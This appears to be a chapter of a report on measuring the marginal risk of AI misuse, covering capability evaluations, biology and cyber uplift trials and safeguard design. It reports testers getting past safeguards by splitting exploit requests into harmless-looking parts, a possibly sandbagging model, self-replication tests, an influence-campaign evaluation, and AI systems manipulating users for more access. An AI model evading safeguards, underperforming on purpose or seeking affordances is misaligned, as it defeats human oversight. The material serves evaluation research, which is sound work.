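A success rate describes people who try. The harm also depends on how many people try and on how much damage each success does. One way to put these together, in home-made notation rather than a standard formula, is

added harm = Σ (*n*₁ · *s*₁ − *n*₀ · *s*₀) · *L*

Here *n* is the number of attempts in a given period, such as a year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the average loss from each success. The subscript 1 marks values with access to the system, and 0 marks values without it. Σ means that the assessor works out the expression for each group of users and adds up the results.

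Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group makes 1,000 attempts a year and access raises the chance of success, *s*, from 1% to 2%. Successes rise from 10 to 20. Now suppose that access leaves *s* at 5% but makes trying so much easier that attempts rise from 200 to 2,000. Successes rise from 10 to 100. A trial that measures only *s* would show a doubling in the first case and no change in the second, even though access adds 10 successes in the first and 90 in the second.

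A larger trial wouldn't fix this. Participants attempt the task because a researcher recruited them to, so *n* is the same in both groups by design. Evidence about *n* has to come from outside the trial, for example from crime reports or signs that some cyberattacks have become cheaper to carry out.

When both numbers change, the effects multiply. The added successes split into three parts:

*n*₁*s*₁ − *n*₀*s*₀ = *n*₀(*s*₁ − *s*₀) + *s*₀(*n*₁ − *n*₀) + (*n*₁ − *n*₀)(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

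If attempts rise from 200 to 2,000 and the success rate rises from 5% to 10%, there are 190 more successes. Of these, 10 are old attempts that now succeed, 90 are new attempts that would have succeeded even at the old rate, and 90 are new attempts that succeed only because the rate rose. An assessor who measured the two changes separately and added them would get 100 instead of 190, because the sum leaves out the last group.

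Newcomers need to be measured separately from people who were already doing the activity, because newcomers are often less skilled. Suppose 200 experienced fraudsters continue to succeed 5% of the time, and 1,800 beginners who would never have tried without AI succeed 1% of the time. The beginners add 18 successes but lower the average success rate from 5% to 1.4%. Someone who looked only at the average would think AI had made fraudsters less effective.

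Anthropic's testing gives a reason to expect such differences between groups. When experts and non-experts tried to plan biological attacks with Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model more often caught its errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. The tenant given the wrong statute had the same problem, but in attack planning the uncaught errors protect other people.

If access also allows a worse kind of attack, the assessor can use separate values of *L*, *L*₁ and *L*₀. Defences matter too, since an email scanner lowers *s* and good backups lower *L*. Tse and colleagues make a similar point without a formula. They weigh the setting in which people use a model, the people who might do harm with it and the abilities it gives them against the resilience of the society affected. The same model can therefore pose an acceptable or unacceptable risk, depending on how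 well prepared a society is when the model comes out. They recommend an overall judgement rather than a test for each factor, which is realistic but leaves outsiders little to check.

Hardly anyone will have good figures for every term, and a formula full of guesses can look more scientific than it is. But the formula is still useful for finding what an argument leaves out. For example, someone who infers danger from a high benchmark score has said something about *s* for an unspecified group, but hasn't addressed *n* or what the group could do before.

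### The marginal risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that discussions of AI risk most often neglected the terms with the subscript 0. Their framework is the basis for the advice on marginal risk in *AI safety is not a model property*, which some of them also wrote. The framework is for assessing how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. It has six steps, borrowed from threat modelling in computer security, which assessors go through separately for each kind of misuse. The table gives the steps with the paper's two examples, which its writers called preliminary.

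| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making intimate images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know and of public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw that works | People have long used Photoshop, and a bot on the Telegram messaging app made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
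| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, build protection in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws | Platforms remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between them |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | The writers knew of no successful use by attackers | People have adapted open-weight models to depict specific people, non-experts can use the results, and there are known victims |
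| 5. Ask how easily new defences could meet it | AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws | Nobody can recall models that run on a phone, but authorities can act against versions tailored for this purpose and against distribution |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | People will go on misusing existing models even if future ones have strong safeguards |

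This reasoning is behind the two verdicts that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay repeated, low added risk for software flaws and considerable added risk for intimate images. The steps match the formula fairly closely. Existing risk is *n*₀*s*₀*L*, the evidence in step 4 concerns *n*₁ and *s*₁, and defences reduce *s* and *L*. Skilled Photoshop users could already make intimate images, so the change was mostly that more people could make them, with less effort. Comparing only experts would have missed most of that change.

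The writers then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one each on phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They found that six were incomplete and so couldn't show on their own that open-weight models had added risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. These gaps also help explain why people argued without addressing each other's points, since one study might describe a new threat in detail while another concentrated on defences.

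The finding about software flaws is now out of date. It relied on there being no known successful attacks in early 2024, but in 2026 the strongest models routinely write working attacks in tests. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved, and the steps of the analysis don't depend on the 2024 evidence. Someone redoing it today would look most closely at the assumption in the last row, that defenders will keep better access to the best tools. Developers who give their most capable models to vetted defenders first are in effect trying to make that assumption true.

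The framework has acknowledged limits. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, so it can't settle by itself whether to release anything. It doesn't cover unforeseen dangers. It can show that a model's developer and a social media platform need to act together, but it doesn't give either a reason to do so.

### When the baseline moves

Comparing each release with what already exists can let small increases in harm add up even when each release looks acceptable, as Tse and colleagues warn. Suppose a company releases any model that adds fewer than five successful attacks a year to those already happening. If each of its next twelve models adds four, all of them pass, and there are 48 more attacks a year than at the start.

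Competition makes the problem worse. Once one company has released a dangerous model, each rival can truthfully say that releasing a similar one would add almost nothing to what people can already do. Tse and colleagues' advice has a similar weakness. They reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and recommend lighter measures for those well below. Each time the closed models improve, an open-weight model of a given ability qualifies for lighter measures, though what people can do with it hasn't changed. The rule also compares the models' abilities, even though safeguards may prevent the public from using the closed model's. An open-weight model that merely matched such a closed model could therefore add a great deal to what people can do.

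In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for the next version of the two models, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised a similar worry about the biological assessments. The new model did slightly better across them, and he wrote, "The frog continues to boil." He agreed with Anthropic that it had not crossed the higher biological threshold, and thought it unlikely that this improvement had made the decisive difference. But he doubted that the method would give advance warning of the model that did, and he wanted Anthropic to say what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

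The obvious response is to fix the baseline at a date. If the baseline is the world before the company's first release, the twelfth model comes with 48 extra attacks a year, and any limit below that would have stopped the series earlier. Kapoor and colleagues say that assessors can use baselines other than the present situation, including hypothetical ones. Some work on biological risk already uses a 2023 baseline. Tse and colleagues suggest a looser approach, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their thresholds.

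A fixed baseline can overstate what holding back one release would achieve. If eleven models are already out and nobody can withdraw them, holding back the twelfth prevents four attacks a year, not 48. The moving baseline is therefore better for a company deciding on one release, provided it counts only what people can really get elsewhere. The fixed baseline shows whether the total has become unacceptable, which matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on defences or whether to set a common limit for all developers. An assessor should probably report both, because a company that reports only the moving baseline will rarely find that its own release matters much.

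Fixed baselines also get harder to reproduce in a trial. A researcher can tell the control group not to use chatbots, but its members may have learned from them for years, and the web pages they find may also be written by AI. The control group would then do better than people would have in 2023, and the trial would understate the change since then.

### One model with two names

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, or trained parameters. Fable is for general use. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic lets only vetted people and organisations use it directly. Because the weights are the same, any difference in what people can do with the two products comes from the safeguards and access rules.

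Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate AI model then decides whether to block the conversation. If it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place on most interfaces.

The table shows who could do what when the models came out. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. A compiled program has been translated into machine code, which is usually all an attacker has when the source code is secret.

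| User | Product | Finding flaws in source code | Finding flaws in compiled programs, writing exploits | Biology with both peaceful and harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5.1 | Yes | No; Opus 4.8 usually answers instead | Restricted |
| Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan | Fable 5.1, and Claude Security, a code scanner that runs on Mythos 5.1 | Yes; the scanner also suggests repairs for a person to review | As for the public | As for the public |
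| Vetted life scientists | Mythos 5.1 | Yes | No; their programme loosens only the biology safeguards | Broader access |
| Vetted security specialists | Opus 5, with Mythos 5.1 promised for the near future | Yes | Broader access | Not part of their programme |
| Anthropic's testers | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests of the model alone correspond to the last row. In one, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known crashes from Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98.0%, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other protections, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos could break into 98% of people's browsers.

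Anthropic published no such score for Fable 5.1, but it did publish both scores for the versions released in June. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the cloud storage company Box, reports them as 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 0.0 for Fable 5 on the Firefox test. The two models have the same weights, so a table of model capabilities could list either number. The high score shows what the model could contribute if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights. The zero is closer to what an ordinary customer gets if they don't seriously try to get around the safeguards.

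Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked every test of hacking ability, and Anthropic concludes from this that Fable gives no uplift on cybersecurity tasks relative to Opus 4.8. The claim usefully names a baseline, but that baseline is another Anthropic model, and the comparison doesn't show how much Opus 4.8 adds to what people could do with the internet alone. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's simulated attacks on Fable's safeguards, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If so, the attackers succeeded even though Fable itself may well have added nothing.

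The claim is also broader than the evidence for it. Anthropic lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, so customers do get the new model's help with that cybersecurity task. Anthropic's reason is that defenders are more likely than attackers to have the source code, which is true of a company's private software but much less so of open-source software, where everybody has it. But in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws and improved mainly at exploiting them, so the permitted use may add little that is new.

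Skilled users may also be able to hide what they are doing, as we would expect from the argument from hidden context. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits out of Fable 5.1 and never got a complete, working exploit from Fable alone. It did report eleven possible breaks, but Anthropic judged that one was a permitted repair and that in the other ten the testers had divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Dividing a task this way takes skill, so Fable's safeguards may stop beginners almost completely while leaving experts some help, and a single figure for uplift would hide that difference.

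The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. According to paddo, the score was lower because cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. At the June launch, Anthropic said the fallback took over in under 5% of sessions. Box replied that security teams are not a typical sample of sessions. Their ordinary work looks like an attack, so an average over all customers is the wrong figure for them.

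What people could do with Fable also changed without a new model. In July, according to paddo, Fable 5 came back after an export ban and users insisted it had got stupider. An outside benchmarking firm found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later update that made Fable 5's biology safeguards block substantially fewer harmless requests. An assessment of a deployed system therefore needs a date as well as a model name.

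A developer can make such changes in either direction only while it controls access. Tse and colleagues describe the staged release of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through an online service, and finally to everyone as downloadable weights, a step that cannot be reversed.

The next pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on November 9, 2026. Mowshowitz reports from the system card that the two still share one underlying model, and that Mythos differs only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two changes to access. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes, which opens the route for security specialists that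 was only promised in September. Both models are also up to 30% faster than their predecessors and cheaper, at $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $40 per million tokens of output. In the formula, wider access and lower prices first affect *n*, the number of attempts, which no test of the model can measure.

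## What tests of the model alone can show

Developers can test a model before releasing it, so release decisions usually start with such tests. A test for dangerous abilities, or *capability evaluation*, follows much the same steps whatever the danger. The Virology Capabilities Test is a convenient example because several companies report scores on it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

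### One evaluation from start to finish

Evaluators begin with a *threat model*, a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what steps. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns novices trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that they fail mainly because they lack laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge* (know-how gained by practice that is hard to put into words). If so, a model that can't work out why an experiment went wrong won't help them much.

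The tasks then have to match the threat model. Virologists wrote and reviewed the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover practical work such as isolating viruses and growing tissue. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material, so the test measures skills an attacker would need rather than knowledge of weapons.

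The scoring rule makes guessing nearly useless, since four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024. It also makes scores understate knowledge. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right only about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). At 91% per statement, they get it right about 57% of the time.

Evaluators need people's scores to interpret a model's score. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's threshold for concern is 31%, roughly the score needed to be in the top fifth of these experts, while Anthropic uses their average. Both thresholds are based on the scores of the people SecureBio could recruit, not on evidence about how good an adviser a novice would need.

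Next, evaluators choose which version of the model to test. Developers train models to refuse some questions about viruses, and in a raw score a refusal looks the same as ignorance. There are several ways to deal with this:

- Anthropic runs much of its biological testing on a *helpful-only model*, a version with its refusals removed, although even this version occasionally refused.
- SecureBio sometimes reports scores for only the questions that a model answered. This is fair if the refused questions are no harder than the others, but that is a big assumption for a model such as Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90% of a related test on human pathogens.
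- OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit.

The way a test scores refusals can determine whether a model ranks above or below experts. On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%. It scored 90% when refusals were counted as correct, because it had declined to answer about 16 questions.

The remaining preparation is *elicitation*, getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. Evaluators try different instructions and tools, and build *scaffolds*, software that lets a model use tools and divide a task into parts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes an example of the effect. The institute, a government body, spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold without changing the model itself, and the model's success rate on hacking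 tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

Only then do evaluators compare the score with the threshold and decide what to do about it.

### How far models have passed the experts

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outperformed all the experts in April 2026, as Gemini 3.1 Pro already had. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model outperformed every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The newest scores are slightly higher.

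| Who answered | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| 36 virologists, on average | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version, April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | About 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI |

Differences of a few points between models mean little. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, which presumably reflects how much the score varies when the model takes the same test again. But if the 322 questions are a sample of everything one could ask about practical virology, the margin is

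1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322)

or about 5.5 points either way. Even the software that runs the test can change the ranking. When Anthropic updated its version, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. On the old version Mythos 5 had scored 56% and Opus 5 had scored 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend in its own tests. It wrote over 280 open-ended questions on biology and another 280 or more on chemistry, covering topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or similar professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology, and every frontier model that the institute tested beat the experts on troubleshooting. The same models still struggled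 to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. They could find the right sequences in online databases but failed, for example, to put them together in the right order.

Tests of what sounds like a single skill can also give conflicting results. GPT-6 Astra easily beat the virologists at troubleshooting, yet scored only 41% on 108 open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. Both scores were below the threshold of 54%, which was based on 19 scientists with doctorates. An evaluator who used only that test could have concluded that the model was not good enough to worry about. OpenAI ran four tests, found the model above the threshold on the other three, and applied its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution.

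### Why a low score shows more than a high one

If a harm requires an ability that the model lacks, nobody can get that ability from the model, so an assessor can rule out that way of causing the harm. A high score doesn't establish the risk, because the ability alone may not be enough to cause the harm. A novice whose experiment has failed must notice what matters, describe it to the model, and carry out the advice by hand. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a virologist has already noticed and described what matters, and nobody has to carry out the advice. The UK AI Security Institute has written questions with images and wording that imitate how a novice would ask for help, which is closer to real use. Even so, in some trials models working alone have outscored the novices they were meant to assist, so a user's result can be much worse than the model's answer.

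A little probability makes the asymmetry clearer. Call a model dangerous if it would really give novices the help described in the threat model. Let *d* be the chance, before testing, that a new model is dangerous, *a* the chance that a dangerous model passes the test, and *b* the chance that a harmless one passes. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

P(dangerous, given a pass) = *a* × *d* / [*a* × *d* + *b* × (1 − *d*)]

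and the result for a fail replaces *a* and *b* with 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. The table uses invented numbers, with *d* at 30% throughout.

| Test | *a* | *b* | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, well run | 99% | 50% | 46% | Under 1% |
| Same test, poor elicitation | 70% | 50% | 38% | 20% |
| Saturated test | 99% | 98% | 30% | 18%, but hardly any model fails |

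In the first row, a model that fails the test is almost certainly not dangerous, but the assessor can't be sure about one that passes. Poor elicitation makes the test less useful for ruling out danger, because some dangerous models then fail too. *Saturation* means that nearly every new model passes, so a pass doesn't change the assessor's estimate.

The second row explains why evaluators take such care over refusals and tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A low score is therefore evidence of a missing capability only if the model was trying. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably detect it if GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed. But as of late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had not seen any model do this in testing unless instructed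 to.

A low score is also reassuring only if the test measures the right thing. Mythos 5.1 was tested on designing DNA that suppliers' safety screening would miss, and it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic took little reassurance from this result because it thinks the automatic scoring may reject some designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't. It plans to drop the test.

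The Virology Capabilities Test can no longer rule anything out, because every leading model now scores far above the thresholds of 22% and 31%. The best scores are not much above 50%, so they could still rise a long way, but nobody knows what a score of 80% would mean for a novice. In a recorded talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher says that many biology tests are "pretty much saturated". OpenAI thinks that two of the four it used on GPT-6 Astra may be saturated, and is considering retiring them.

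Evaluators have written harder tests for more serious threats. OpenAI's highest biological threshold concerns models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human help. GPT-6 Astra stayed below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's new tests for this, which mostly involve predicting how changes to proteins or viruses affect what they do. These low scores let OpenAI rule out the risk and conclude that the model didn't need its strictest biological safeguards.

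Anthropic could not do the same with Mythos 5.1. In one of its tests for the higher threshold, the model gets a small set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others, and then designs new sequences that should score well. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market for this kind of work have tried the task. Mythos 5.1 did better on average than three quarters of them at design and nine tenths of them at prediction. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because experts who worked with it found that it rarely had new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient". They can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so the company in effect relies on people's experience with the model to do so.

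### What the tests are still good for

Tests of the model alone are much faster than trials with people. SecureBio had access to the unreleased GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. In that time it ran four knowledge tests and two sets of agent tasks, and its experts spent about 22 hours questioning the model. Trials with people take so much more effort that Anthropic may skip them for a model that doesn't advance the frontier.

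The tests are also easy to repeat. SecureBio's public dashboard has results from nine companies over more than three years. Trials with human participants would be hard to compare over that long a period, since each new group would have more experience of AI than the last. A trend measured before release can also warn defenders. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that a capability is coming and the point when malicious people can easily use it.

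The strongest argument for testing the model without its safeguards is that some people will find a way to use it without them. The institute has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past the biology safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards in place, and the model refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best systems. The capability score therefore estimates what the model could help someone do when a safeguard fails.

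Tests of the model alone matter even more for models that people can download. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open-source model that performed roughly as well as the human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and no better than other open-source models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025, from outside data, that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. So a score for today's best closed model also roughly forecasts what anyone will be able to run in less than a year, with the refusals removed, but not who will be able to make use of it.

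### When agents do most of the work

How much the user matters depends on how much of the work is left to the user. The chance of success, *s*, can be split as follows, again in home-made notation:

*s* = *m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

Here *m* is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, which is what a model test measures. The term *h* is the chance that the user applies good work properly, and *c* is the chance that the user notices and fixes bad work.

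Suppose the chatbot drafts a sound deposit letter 70% of the time. The lawyer succeeds with 95% of the good drafts and, by fixing them, with 90% of the bad ones, so she succeeds about 94% of the time overall. The tenant succeeds with 60% of the good drafts and fixes only 5% of the bad ones, so the tenant's overall success rate is about 44%. The model's score of 70% is therefore a poor estimate of either person's success rate.

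An agent could replace the chatbot and read the tenancy agreement, look up the law, write to the landlord and file the claim without stopping for approval. If it does everything, *h* is close to 1 and *c* is close to 0. Both users then succeed about 70% of the time, if the agent works as well as the chatbot did. The tenant gains a great deal, but the lawyer is worse off than before unless she insists on reading the letter first.

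For an agent of this kind, the model's score comes close to measuring what people can do with it. Hacking is probably the nearest real example. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A user would supply the goal, the money and the access, but not much skill. Building the scaffold may still take skill, as the two weeks of work at the UK AI Security Institute suggest, but once someone has published a good one, anyone can use it.

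In biology, an AI model can do only some of the steps alone. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, recovering on average 82% of the original tools' performance. A user without programming skills could hand that work over entirely. But SecureBio's experts found that the model's limited judgement made human input necessary, and someone has to do the physical laboratory work unless machines can do that too. A sensible assessor would go through a threat model step by step, using the AI model's own score for the steps an agent can finish and evidence from people for the rest.

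### An influence campaign with simulated voters

Even a fully automated task can depend on people other than the user. Anthropic tests whether its models can run a deceptive political campaign on social media, against a two-tier threshold. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the steps to set up a campaign that would normally take several skilled groups. Tier 2 requires it to run the whole operation with less than 10% human oversight. The model must also be able to build relationships with its targets, exploit their trust, and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

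The test takes place on imitation social media platforms, where the model can open accounts, publish posts and see how they perform. Over several simulated weeks it tries either to discourage one candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often the model can post, so it has to adapt. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty, and reports the median score out of 32 at the hardest level. The results for helpful-only versions were:

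| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model came so close to the maximum score that the test could no longer distinguish abilities near the threshold. The test also used Claude to simulate the people the campaign was supposed to influence, and a simulation can't show whether a real person would come to trust an account or keep a changed belief. The normally trained models refused to take part.

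Anthropic's reasons are good. The test is convincing on operations, because a model that couldn't keep its accounts running would have failed, which would have ruled out Tier 2. It is weak on persuasion, because simulated voters might be easier or harder to persuade than real ones. They may also respond unusually well to messages from a model trained on similar data, which is a version of the shared-failure problem that McDermid and colleagues describe.

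What a developer should do after an "inconclusive" result is less clear. Anthropic also finds it hard to say whether its models cross the lower threshold for known biological weapons, but it treats them as if they do. For influence campaigns, it left the classification open while continuing to improve its safeguards and working on a more realistic test. Catastrophic harm from a weapon may justify more caution than harm from propaganda. But if a developer can leave the matter open whenever a test saturates, the threshold stops constraining the developer just when models reach it. Anthropic could have said in advance what it would do if the test could no longer rule out Tier 2.

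### Affordances for the AI itself

An agent needs tools and permissions, which some writers call its affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, follows Sharkey and colleagues (2024) in using the word for anything in an AI system's surroundings that gives it a chance to affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code or instruct other AI systems. On this account, a system's capabilities limit what it can do, and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit in a particular setting.

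The terminology isn't settled. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, cites Gaver and uses "affordances" for a system's components and design, including its tools and access controls. It uses "capabilities" for the actions the system can take with them, such as running code. Both usages lose some of Gibson's point. Whether a tool affords anything depends on the system that has it, so a command line affords nothing to a model that can't write commands.

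The AI's affordances and the user's often change together. If the chatbot gets permission to search the tenant's email, it can find the landlord's promise to return the deposit, and the tenant has a stronger case. But one can also change without the other. When Anthropic verifies a biologist and lets her use Mythos, she can do more than she could with Fable, even if both models have the same tools. When a company cuts off an agent's internet connection during internal testing, the agent can do less, but members of the public can do as much as before.

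Checking users' identities defends against people who want to cause harm, but not against an agent that makes a serious mistake, or acts against its instructions, while working for an honest user. Limits on the agent's permissions can help with both. OpenAI applied such limits to GPT-6 Astra before its release, when only employees could use it, isolating the model more strictly and monitoring all its tool use.

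A system can also have a tool with limits on how it uses it. Stix and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions when a system needs an affordance to do its job. The tenant's agent could be allowed to read his email and write drafts, but not send them. He could then show the letter to someone who knows housing law before sending it.

When capability tests can no longer rule out a risk that comes from the AI rather than from its users, limits on the AI's affordances offer another way to do so. The UK AI Security Institute tests skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers. On 11 simplified tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. Even a model that passed them all couldn't copy itself from a machine with no connection to any other. This is true only while those limits stay in place, and Stix and colleagues warn that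 advanced systems might one day manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances.

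## Trials of AI help with biology on paper and computer

The first two large trials of whether AI helps people plan a biological attack came out in January 2024, and neither found a clear effect. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, describes one in which teams of experts played malicious groups planning an attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". The models could still refuse requests, and the teams struggled to get past these refusals, so the trial tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. The trial also had only 15 groups of three. A forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, quotes RAND's warning that the method was sensitive to who was in each team.

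OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 students and 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience. OpenAI randomly assigned members of each group to use either the internet alone or both the internet and GPT-4. The experts assigned GPT-4 used a research version that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that both trials had too many limitations for their findings to be conclusive.

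Stronger models soon gave different results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In July 2025 the institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it covered, apparently leaving out OpenAI's older one. Comparing Anthropic's result with RAND's doesn't show how much of the change came from better models, because Anthropic had also removed the refusals.

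### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

A much fuller account of what novices do with AI comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. The researchers counted as novices people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and they ran two trials side by side:

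- Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each of them alternated between working with AI and working without it, so the researchers could compare people with themselves.
- Forty-seven people with a background in science or engineering, all of whom could program, took on longer problems and coding tasks. Most did a single task, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to have AI or not.

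Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The AI group could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could check one model's answer against another's. The control group used ordinary web search with Google's AI summaries turned off.

The table shows the scores that Zhang and colleagues discuss in their text. A dash means that they don't state a figure there.

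| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | — |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | — | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on biology research skills | — | 42.2% | — | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | — | 27.8% | — | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |
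| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | — | — |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | — | — |

Overall, accuracy was about 5% for the controls and a little over 17% for novices with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper says the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure in the same words.

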